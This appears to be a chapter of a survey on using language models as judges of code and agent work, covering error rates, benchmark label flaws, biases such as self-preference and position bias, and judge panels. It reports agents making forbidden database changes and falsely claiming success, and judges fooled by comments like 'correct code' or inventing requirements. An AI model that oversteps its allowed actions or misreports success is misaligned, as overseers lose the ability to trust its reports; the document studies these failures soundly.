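Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models one program at a time and asked whether it met its written requirement. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. The programs came from HumanEval, from MBPP and from QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms that each have one known defect. Every correct program had a buggy counterpart with the same requirement.

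Jin and Chen compared three prompts. The Direct prompt asked only for YES or NO. A second prompt also asked for a brief explanation. The Full prompt asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was NO, an explanation and a corrected program.

Judges rejected more correct programs when they had to justify their verdicts. Averaged over the five models and three benchmarks, false rejections rose from 41.9% with the Direct prompt to 60.7% with the Full prompt, which requires a justification. False acceptances fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. Jin and Chen suggest that detailed prompts bias models towards finding fault. The Full prompt's wording could contribute to this, since two of its three steps apply only if the program is wrong.

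If these figures were typical of current models, judges would be nearly useless for screening code, because they would reject about half of all correct code.

### Farrag's replication

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November with the original programs, labels and scoring but six newer models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. These models rejected 14.9% of correct programs on the Direct prompt and 20.3% on the Full prompt, about a third of the original rates. The proportional increase from the Direct to the Full prompt was similar to that in the original experiment.

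Farrag then checked whether the labels were right. The code meant to verify the MBPP programs defined a function containing three assertions but never called it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag called the assertions, all the buggy programs failed, and so did 26 of the 533 entries labelled correct. Those 533 entries covered only 91 different problems, so a judge's verdict on one faulty program could count as several errors. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompts told judges to ignore.

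Farrag reran all the programs on the strongest public tests available, dropped those whose labels the tests did not support, and added Java versions of the HumanEval problems. This left 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled buggy. Farrag then examined all 135 programs labeled correct that at least one judge had rejected on the Full prompt, trying inputs suggested by the judges' objections and by the written requirements. This and other checks exposed defects in 79 supposedly correct programs that had survived the audit.

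One MBPP task, for instance, is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the supposedly correct program returns 6, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The benchmark would count a judge's correct rejection of this program as a false rejection.

| Judges and labels | False rejections, Direct prompt | False rejections, Full prompt |
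|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after removing programs shown to be defective | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows include the Java programs and are averaged slightly differently, so not all of the drop from the second row comes from better labels.

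Farrag treats 10.6% and 16.0% as the main results and the last row as a sensitivity check, because the search for defects concentrated on programs that judges had rejected. A defective program that every judge accepted would probably still count as correct, which makes the last row slightly too favourable to the judges. The third row is clearly too harsh on them, because it counts rejections of programs shown to be faulty as mistakes.

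The false rejection rates also depend on what counts as a defect. Twenty-nine of the programs fail only at numeric limits, for example when a number is too large for Java's integer type. Counting those programs as correct gives false rejection rates of 5.0% and 8.7%. A reasonable estimate for these judges is therefore 4% to 5% when they give only a verdict and 6% to 9% when they must also give an explanation and a fix.

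On average, the judges accepted only about 1% of buggy programs on either prompt, but they differed widely in how often they rejected correct ones. On the labels checked with stronger tests, GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8% of correct programs on the Direct prompt, while GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag added later, rejected 3.8% on the Full prompt, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

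### What the explanation and the fix are worth

The Full prompt leads to more false rejections, but it also produces useful fixes and explanations. When a judge using it correctly rejected a buggy program, the judge's fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two most thorough test suites. Other models graded the explanations and found that 99.5% identified the planted defect. No person checked those grades, but the grading models did well on control explanations that Farrag had deliberately made wrong.

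Suppose 10 of 100 submitted programs are buggy. At the lowest rates, both prompts catch 9.9 of the 10. The Direct prompt also rejects 3.3 correct programs. The Full prompt rejects 5.3 but supplies 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. Because correct programs outnumber buggy ones nine to one, a quarter of the Direct prompt's rejections and about a third of the Full prompt's would be wrong. A developer who reads the reasons can discard many of these false alarms, but a system that blocks every rejected program cannot.

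Applying the judges' fixes automatically would be risky, because 17.5% of the fixes they proposed for programs labelled correct failed the tests or did not run.

The fixes can also help identify false rejections. Jin and Chen proposed running the original program and the judge's fix on the same inputs. If the two behave identically, or the fix fails where the original works, their filter reverses the rejection. In Farrag's tests on the Python programs, this reduced false rejections from 12.5% to 8.6% but raised false acceptances from 0.8% to 1.2%. In 82 other cases, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs. The written requirement supported the fix in 57 of those cases and the original program in 2, further evidence that many of the judges' objections were sound.

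### Hardware code

Mahmud ran a similar test on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The test used RTLReviewBench, which has 114 pairs of circuit modules, each module 6 to 134 lines long. A simulator confirmed that one module in each pair works and the other doesn't. Most of the bugs are real mistakes made by language models. Judges saw one module at a time.

| Judge | False acceptances | False rejections |
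|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 judges missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. A low miss rate is therefore a poor guide to a judge's quality. GPT-4.1 missed fewer bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5 largely because it rejected most of the work it judged.

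Mahmud read the false rejections and found three common causes. Judges misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those for how many bits a value takes up. They invented requirements about timing, reset behaviour or coding style that were not in the specification. They also treated constructs that are legal in SystemVerilog, a newer version of the language, as errors. The prompt may have contributed to these errors, since it told judges not to assume that syntactically valid code was correct.

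Some of the reference labels were unreliable here too. Mahmud removed six of the initial 120 pairs because the "buggy" module was logically equivalent to the correct one and failed only due to how the simulator handles timing. Those six pairs accounted for half of the missed bugs.

### Reasoning before or after the verdict

Mahmud's default form put the verdict before the reason. A language model writes its text in order, so a verdict written first can't draw on the explanation, unless the model has already reasoned in hidden text. In 15 responses, a judge gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. For example, Gemma 4 31B called a module correct, then noted that it computed XOR when the specification required XNOR, which gives the opposite output.

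A revised form put the reason before the verdict and included an instruction to trace the circuit step by step. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it made fewer false rejections. Mahmud then tested the two changes separately on the three models that had benefited. Putting the reason first raised average accuracy by 8 points, while adding only the tracing instruction lowered it by 1 point. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length.

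This may explain part of Jin and Chen's result. All their prompts asked for the verdict first, and several of their models do not reason before answering. Their finding that explanations make judges worse might therefore not apply when the prompt asks for the explanation first.

Asking the same judge several times did not help. Mahmud took the majority of five answers from each of three models, and accuracy either stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. All five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of modules, so a judge that misapplies a Verilog rule usually does so every time.

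### Planted bugs and real ones

Most of the defects in Farrag's programs were planted, and judges may find planted bugs easier to spot than real ones. Mahmud tested this on 42 circuit designs. Each design had one version with a real mistake by a language model and another with a single operator or value changed. The 12 judges missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Farrag's figure of about 1% is therefore probably too low for bugs that models make themselves.

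Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*. Their judges did well on model-written code but failed to tell correct solutions from minimally altered copies. However, these judges scored each solution's quality, whereas Mahmud's and Farrag's decided whether the code met its specification. A program with one wrong operator is still nearly all good code, so it may score almost the same as the correct version, much like the ties Jiang and colleagues saw.

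Fedrushkov and colleagues also measured how probable a model finds a piece of code, given the task. This probability consistently separated correct solutions from altered copies, since an odd operator in familiar code is improbable, but it did worse than a judge on code that models had written. It could be useful as a second signal, though it measures how usual the code looks, and unusual code can be correct.

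These studies all use short, self-contained programs. A patch to a large project depends on other code that the judge may not see, so the judge's error rates on such patches could be considerably higher.

### Judging what an agent did

Some agents act on records instead of writing code. In tau2-bench, an agent plays a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop. It talks to a simulated customer, follows a policy document, and can make changes in a database, such as cancelling a booking. The benchmark grades the agent by comparing its actions and the final database with a recorded correct answer.

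Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 of these conversations and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the transcripts. The judge was not given the correct answer or the policy, as is common outside benchmarks. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's grading on only 56.2% of conversations.

The judge was consistent mainly because it passed almost everything. From the counts Im reports, it passed about 96% of the conversations, including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. A grader that passed 96% at random would agree with itself 92% of the time. The judge's kappa with the benchmark's grading works out to about 0.07, so its verdicts were a very poor guide to whether the database ended up right.

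The benchmark's grading can be wrong too, so two people also labelled 120 of the conversations. One was Im and the other a colleague, and neither saw any grader's verdict while labelling. Im reports each grader's errors as a share of all conversations. Dividing them by the estimated shares of bad and good work (43% and 57%) gives the usual error rates:

| Grader | False acceptances | False rejections |
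|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% |
| Rule on whether the agent changed the database | 50% | 3% |
| Benchmark's own grading | 16% | 20% |

These rates concern whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, was far less lenient, but it still missed nearly twice as many failures as the benchmark's grading did.

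In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the airline to cancel, and the agent cancelled it anyway. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 in the main experiment and 10 when it saw the uncut transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6. With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people had judged fully correct. Giving the judge more information made it stricter but less accurate overall.

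The rule in the table caught all 11 without using a model. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. Its perfect score follows from Im's definition, which counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none, exactly what the rule detects. The rule also used the benchmark's specification of which tasks should lead to a change, which the judges did not have. It could not detect a change that was called for but had the wrong content, such as a booking on the wrong date. The rule caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which the people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database.

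Rules can also be too rigid. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that eight rules applied to agents' actions caught every fault of four types but none of two others. A further rule, requiring the agent to use its tools in a set order, caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types but also flagged 27 of 47 runs that the study's own checker had passed.

Judges do much better when they see the same evidence as the objective check. In ProductWebBench, a judge given the evidence the automatic checks had used agreed with them on 97.7% of 555 cases (kappa 0.83). In all 13 disagreements, the judge passed a case that the checks had failed. These were only 2.5% of the cases that failed the checks, but more than a quarter of the 47 that the judge passed, because just 34 cases had passed the checks.

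Judges are also more accurate when the question is narrower. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a judge compared two runs by an agent and decided whether they were equivalent, which doesn't require knowing what the policy allows. A check against the database confirmed 88% of the pairs the judge called equivalent, and the judge recognised 93% of the pairs that were equivalent.

### Reading a web page's code or using the page

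LLM judges can assess a web page by reading its code, looking at a screenshot or operating the page. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 654 pairs of web pages that models had built from the same request. Experts labelled one page in each pair as better or called a tie. People who compared the pages agreed with these labels about 85% of the time. The best model, GPT-4.1, agreed 70% of the time when it compared the two pages' code and screenshots. Judges that scored each page separately did worse, as they did on CodeJudgeBench.

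Li and colleagues also built an agent that planned tests for each page, carried them out by clicking and typing, and summarised the results. It agreed with the experts only 61% of the time, because mistakes in planning and in operating the page added up.

On a separate set of questions about whether a page could do a particular thing, the two methods made opposite errors. Judges that read the code had low precision, meaning many features they said worked did not. The code for a search box can look fine even if nothing happens when a visitor presses Enter. Agents that used the page had low recall, meaning they missed many features that did work. An agent that fails to click a small button may conclude that the feature is broken.

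Li and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer agents are better at operating web pages, so the second kind of error has probably become less common. Using both methods still makes sense, because agreement between two judges with opposite weaknesses is better evidence than either verdict alone. If the two disagree, a person can try the feature.

### Judges that could run the program

A judge that can run code may still run the wrong check. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that models wrote to simulate processes such as loan applications. People use these programs to find out what would have happened if something had been different. In one case, every applicant in the records had taken exactly one day to fill in a form, and the program assumed one day for everyone. It reproduced the records perfectly, but when asked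 what would happen if one applicant finished in a second, it still allowed a full day.

The researchers' checking program, Vouch, looks for faults like this by making small changes. It might add an hour to another applicant's form and check that the results change. Vouch then accepts or declines each answer without knowing the right one. The researchers compared it with judges based on Claude Haiku 5.5, using questions whose answers they had computed separately. A judge can avoid errors by accepting very few answers, so they made each comparison at the same number of accepted answers.

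About 4.4% of the answers from programs built by Claude models were wrong before any checking. When a judge read the program, the question and the answer, 1.1% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 0.2% for Vouch. A judge that could also run the program let through 1.4% on a different sample, where Vouch let through none. Judges based on the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 made no errors, but their samples contained at most four wrong answers, too few to tell whether they differ from Vouch.

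The judge with access to the program ran it for only 41.8% of the answers and decided the rest by reading. Its Sonnet version ran the program for 11 of 50 answers. The prompt did not tell the judges how to test, so better instructions might have helped. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the same setup failed to return a usable verdict on 38 of 150 answers.

Vouch rejected 7.1% of correct answers, and it needed tests written in advance for each kind of question. After a rule change added one worker to a process, Vouch declined every answer because the old programs no longer matched the records. Another method had a model read the rules and work out the answer itself, then accepted the program's answer only if the two matched. It still accepted answers to 47% of the questions about the changed process, and none of the accepted answers was wrong.

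Farrag saw a related problem when OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed the HumanEval programs with permission to run Python. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18%), though some of those may have been defective. The agent used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own fixed version instead of the submitted program. A successful run of the fix doesn't show that the original was broken. Running the original on an input that should expose the alleged fault would test the objection directly, and a team using such a judge can check its logs to see whether it did this.

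## Biases of model judges and what makes a judge neutral

A judge is biased when something irrelevant to the quality of the work, such as its author or its place in the prompt, consistently shifts verdicts in one direction. Random mistakes shrink the differences between models' scores, but a bias can change which model ranks first. Zheng and colleagues described biases related to answer order, answer length and whether the judge wrote the answer in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading judge. Researchers have since measured these biases in newer models and found others specific to code.

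### Measuring a bias

Researchers usually measure a judge's bias by perturbation. They take work already known to be correct or incorrect, change one feature that should not affect the verdict, ask the judge to grade it again, and count how many verdicts change.

Some verdicts change even if the prompt stays the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked an unspecified GPT model twice which of two programs was correct, and it gave the same answer for 85% of pairs. If editing the prompt changes 15% of verdicts, that is therefore evidence of bias only if most of the changes go the same way. Researchers also need to test the judge on both correct and wrong programs, because a feature that makes it more lenient looks like an improvement if all the programs are correct.

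### Answer order

Researchers can test a judge for order bias by swapping the two answers it compares. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran this test on judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), using 194 general prompts. The judges chose the first answer 78% of the time, and swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

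Noise alone can't produce a disagreement rate that high. If a judge picks the better answer with probability $q$, independently each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most 50%. A higher rate means the judge is partly choosing by the answers' position.

These models date from 2024. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) includes newer ones and reports two accuracy figures for each judge. One leaves out pairs on which the verdict flipped when the two options were swapped. The other seems to count flipped verdicts as wrong, since some judges score far below 50% on a two-way choice. The ratio of the two suggests that GPT-5 flipped, or gave no usable verdict, on about 14% of code completions and 24% of code edits, and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 18% and 28%.

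The direction of the bias also varies, as Jiang and colleagues' results had suggested. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B was more accurate when the correct program came second (75% against 68%), while Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was more accurate when it came first (61% against 44%). A fixed correction would therefore not work for all judges.

### Comments, variable names and claims of success

Programs can carry text that has no effect when they run. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether it affects judges. They took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong human solution per problem, and removed all comments. Then they made one superficial change at a time and asked six models whether each program was correct. These are the results for two of the models on Python:

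| Change to the program | GPT-4o, false acceptances | GPT-4o, false rejections | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, false acceptances | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 15.3% | 19.3% | 35.8% |
| Comment "correct code" | 49.0% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 39.2% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 36.8% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 29.0% | 20.4% | 13.2% | 46.8% |
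| Comments describing a different task | 17.5% | 39.5% | 14.5% | 51.3% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 44.6% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 27.0% |
| One unused function | 32.8% | 22.3% | 19.8% | 39.3% |

The comment "correct code" mostly made the judges more lenient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted many more wrong programs and rejected far fewer correct ones, so the sum of its two error rates barely changed. But if 30% of an agent's programs were correct, this judge would pass 33% of the agent's programs without the comment and 49% with it.

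Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases, without running them, before giving its verdict. On wrong Python programs, this reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment from 12 percentage points to 7, but also lowered the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs from 72% to 67%.

The effects are probably smaller in current models. The judges in Farrag's 2026 replication accepted only about 1% of buggy programs, which suggests that misleading comments would do much less harm, at least on short programs. That study did not add misleading comments, though, so it can't show how much of the bias remains.

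A judge can also see claims about the work outside the code. Zhao and colleagues took the pairs from CodeJudgeBench and added a one-sentence label for each answer to the judge's prompt, without changing the answers. They tested eleven labels, always placing the one under test on the first answer. The table shows the share of code generation pairs in which the judge chose the first answer.

| Label on the first answer | Qwen3-4B, first answer correct | Qwen3-4B, first answer wrong | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first answer correct | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first answer wrong |
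|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 25% | 61% | 56% |
| A refined revision | 77% | 35% | 87% | 83% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76% | 33% | 93% | 92% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 58% | 20% | 30% | 28% |

With the "confident" label, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer over 90% of the time, whether that answer was right or wrong. Its verdicts also became more repeatable (two runs agreed on 86% of pairs, up from 59%) but no more accurate.

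Both models are small, and Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases. But labels also affected the larger GPT model. Describing the correct program as refined raised the model's accuracy on code generation from 80% to 89%, and describing it as highly detailed lowered accuracy to 70%. Zhao and colleagues tested the labels on GPT only when the first answer was correct, so they did not measure how often a label would lead it to accept a wrong answer.

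A judge can reasonably use a label that describes one program as a revision edited for correctness, because the label is relevant evidence if it is true. The fault lies in a grading system that passes unchecked statements to the judge. Agents routinely produce such statements because they usually end a task by reporting what they did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined tau2-bench conversations in which the agent claimed success but the benchmark's own check recorded a failure. The agents' confident wording systematically misled LLM judges, while a lightweight classifier was enough to detect these cases.

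### Length

Length bias is a preference for longer work regardless of what the extra length adds. To test for it in code, Moon and colleagues inserted functions that the program never calls. Adding one such function had no consistent effect across judges. Adding eight made the Python programs five to six times as long, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate rose from 37% to 53% while its false rejection rate fell from 20% to 11%.

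Describing an answer as long affects judges differently from its actual length. In the label experiments, all three judges were less likely to choose an answer when it was called extended and detailed. Telling judges to ignore length may therefore do little to reduce the effect of actual length. Mittal and colleagues' prompts included such an instruction, but the judges still valued detailed explanations of code more than developers did.

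Model judges may also equate wordiness with length more than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. This doesn't show whether judges reward verbosity, but it suggests that a criterion such as "not too wordy" could lead a judge to penalise a long answer that needs its length.

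### Developers' preferences and needless error handling

Mittal and colleagues compared 13 judges with the choices developers had made while working. They used about 500 pairs each of code completions, chat answers and edits. Their tool, TRACE, works in three steps:

1. Each judge picks the better response in every pair.
2. A language model derives ten criteria for each kind of task, such as clarity or error handling, and another scores which response does better on each.
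3. A regression estimates how much weight each criterion has in the developers' choices and in each judge's choices.

Even on pairs where the judge gave the same verdict after the two responses were swapped, the best judge for each kind of task agreed with the developer only 68% of the time on completions, 67% on chat answers and 56% on edits. Part of the disagreement reflects differences in taste between developers. On 30 pairs of each kind, the majority of a group of human annotators agreed with the original developer 83% of the time on completions, 70% on chat answers and 67% on edits.

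For completions, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the logic matched the expected behaviour, and less to clarity. This may not be a fault, because a developer who accepts a completion after a glance may have missed a bug. These results therefore measure how well a judge predicts what developers like more than how well it can tell whether code works.

The study lists 35 cases in which a judge's weight for a criterion differed detectably from the developers'. It compared 13 judges on 30 criteria, so about 20 of the 390 comparisons would show a difference by chance at the 95% level. Patterns that recur across judges are more convincing than single differences. For example, four judges, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, gave explanations in chat more weight than the developers did.

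The evidence that judges reward needless error handling, such as checks for inputs that can never occur, is much weaker than the evidence for the other biases, although people often make this claim. Mittal and colleagues give one example, in which the user chose the simpler version of an edit and the judge chose the more robust one. But the criterion for robustness and error handling is not among the 35 cases. The nearest case is a small scoring model that gave too much weight to careful handling of data types, a criterion that also mentions errors. Mahmud found that judges invent requirements when grading circuit designs, which is consistent with this bias.

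To test directly whether a judge rewards unnecessary checks, researchers could take correct patches, add a check for an input that the specification rules out, confirm that the program's behaviour is otherwise unchanged, and see whether the judge's score rises. The test would be useful because reviewers object to such additions, as METR's reviewers did to unnecessary type checks.

### Preference for a judge's own work

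Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output higher than it deserves. Family preference is the same tendency towards other models from the same developer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference in recent models, though on medical answers instead of code. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without model names.

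On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the average effect was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

Comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer is important, because a strong model has good reason to rank its own answers highly. Awuni and colleagues show how misleading the alternative can be:

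| | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Support its own judge gave the other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 46.0% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 50.1% |

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more support than the other judges gave the same answers. Support is the share of comparisons won, with a tie counting as half. Across all four families, this gain ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The bias is harder to see when one judge's support for different families is compared, because some families' answers are more popular with every judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen, whose answers were popular with every judge, 16 points more than it gave other families. The Yi judge gave Yi, whose answers were unpopular, slightly less than it gave others.

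Much of this preference seems to come from familiarity. In that study, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, word by word, as text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, but it would explain why removing model names has so little effect on the preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places.

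### Separating self-preference from quality

Comparing judges can also mislead, because the other judges may be wrong. Suppose a model's answer gives the correct dose of a drug, but the other models would give a different dose. As a judge, the model will rank that answer higher than the other judges do, and its accurate ranking will look like bias.

For code, researchers can settle the question by running it. The procedure is:

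1. Have the judge's model and another model of similar ability solve the same problems, and run thorough tests on all the programs.
2. Keep the problems that both models got wrong.
3. Have the judge grade both wrong programs for each problem, without names.
4. Compare its false acceptance rates for the two authors.

Suppose the judge accepts 12% of its own wrong programs and 5% of the other model's. The 7-point gap may exist because its own mistakes are harder to detect, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's were for Claude 4 Sonnet in CodeJudgeBench. Running a judge from a third model family on the same programs can check this. If it accepts 11% and 4%, respectively, nearly all of the gap comes from the programs. The same procedure works for false rejections, using problems that both models solved.

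Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured whether judges favor their own programs, using 177 programming problems and 5,685 unit tests. Judges predicted whether a program would pass each test. For the tests that programs had failed, the researchers divided the rate at which each judge wrongly said "pass" for its own programs by the same rate for unrelated models' programs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5, while several smaller models were close to 1.

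GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio of 20 could mean that it wrongly passed 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models', or 2% and 0.1%. The formula also combines easy and hard problems. A strong model fails mainly on hard problems, where any judge makes more mistakes, so part of the 20 probably reflects difficulty. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty, but GPT-5's true ratio could be much lower.

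*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues for this kind of correction. It compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for an equally wrong answer from a similar model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored selections that they and other models had made. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and for two judges that gave nearly everything high marks. Self-preference is real in some judges and tasks, but a raw gap between a judge's scores for itself and for others is poor evidence of it.

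### Five conditions for neutrality

A judge's neutrality depends on the set-up as well as the model. These conditions address the biases described above, with varying success:

- The judge comes from a different family than any of the models it compares. This removes the most direct route for self-preference, worth 3 to 8 points of support in the study by Awuni and colleagues and more than a full place out of eight in the medical rankings. It can't guarantee independence, because developers sometimes train models on other companies' output.
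- The judge can't see who wrote the work. This prevents it from reacting to a name. When Zhao and colleagues labelled the correct answer as the work of a well-known model, GPT's accuracy at choosing between unit tests fell from 77% to 63%. But all eight medical judges favoured themselves without seeing any names, so hiding authorship is no substitute for using another family.
- The judge sees each pair in both orders. Averaging the verdicts cancels a pure preference for one position. The cost is that a flipped pair becomes a tie, which discards any real preference the judge had. In the panel with 55% reversals, that means losing more than half of the comparisons. Grading each piece separately avoids the problem.
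- The same written rubric applies to every piece. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges marked separate criteria than when they compared two answers directly. In the medical study, where judges ranked eight answers at once, self-preference persisted with and without a list of criteria. A rubric therefore seems to help most when it replaces direct comparison.
- The judge does not see the agent's claims about its own work. The experiments with the "correct code" comment show what is at stake: 12 to 25 points of false acceptances on Python, depending on the judge. Removing all comments cost the judges in CodeJudgeBench very little accuracy. If documentation is part of the task, a separate call can grade it.

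None of these studies tests all five conditions together, so it is unclear how much bias would remain if a judge met them all. A team can check its own set-up by changing what the judge sees. For example, grading fifty patches known to be wrong, each with and without a confident summary, would be enough to reveal an effect as large as those in the table above.

### Why more judges do not cancel shared errors

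Another common remedy is a panel of judges that decides by majority vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 20% of wrong patches. If their errors are independent, a majority of three accepts a wrong patch with probability

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

Now suppose that 9% of wrong patches fool every judge, perhaps because the judges all misread the same library function. If each judge still accepts 20% of wrong patches in total, it must accept about 12% of the other wrong patches, independently of the other judges.

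| Judges on the panel | False acceptances, independent errors | False acceptances, 9% of wrong patches fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 12.7% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 9.2% |

More judges remove the individual slips, but the rate can never fall below 9%.

The amount of overlap in this example is realistic. The correlation between any two judges' errors works out to about 0.40. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 people's answers as the reference verdict. A standard formula converts such a correlation, $r$, into the number of independent votes that $n$ judges are worth:

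$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The result stays below $1/r$, or about 2.6, no matter how many judges of this kind one adds. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

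People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so the figures may not carry over to code, where running the program can settle a disagreement. A panel can still beat an average judge, and it dilutes self-preference because a model's own family has only one of several votes. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of families on a panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

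Agreement within a panel of model judges is weak evidence that its members are right. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's own description of itself, while people's ratings of the same samples did not. Adding judges would make that mistake look better supported. A grader that works differently, such as a test suite, is more likely to catch errors the panel misses.

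### The same checks applied to tests

A unit test gives the same result no matter who wrote the patch, and adding comments or a confident summary doesn't change that result. Tests therefore pass most of the perturbation checks in this section automatically.

But tests reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote them. Perturbing the structure of the code can expose these assumptions too. Someone can rename a private function in the reference solution, or move its logic elsewhere, and run the tests again. If the tests fail although the program behaves as before, they are too strict.

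Tests written by a language model may also favour that model's own patches. If the model misreads a requirement the same way when writing the code and the tests, its wrong patch passes and another model's correct patch fails. As with judges, the remedy is to have a model from a different family, or a person, write the tests.

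## Rubrics for qualities that tests do not capture

METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests, often because the code fell short of their project's standards. A rubric breaks such standards into separate items, so that a program can grade some and a model can grade the rest.

### What a program can check

Besides running tests of the new behaviour, a program can check several things that maintainers look for in review:

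- Regressions. The project's existing tests should still pass.
- Formatting. A linter, which is a program that flags breaches of coding conventions, should find nothing to report.
- Scope. The patch should change only the files it needs to, and not many more lines than necessary.
- New tests. If the agent added tests for a bug, they should fail on the old code, where the bug is still present.

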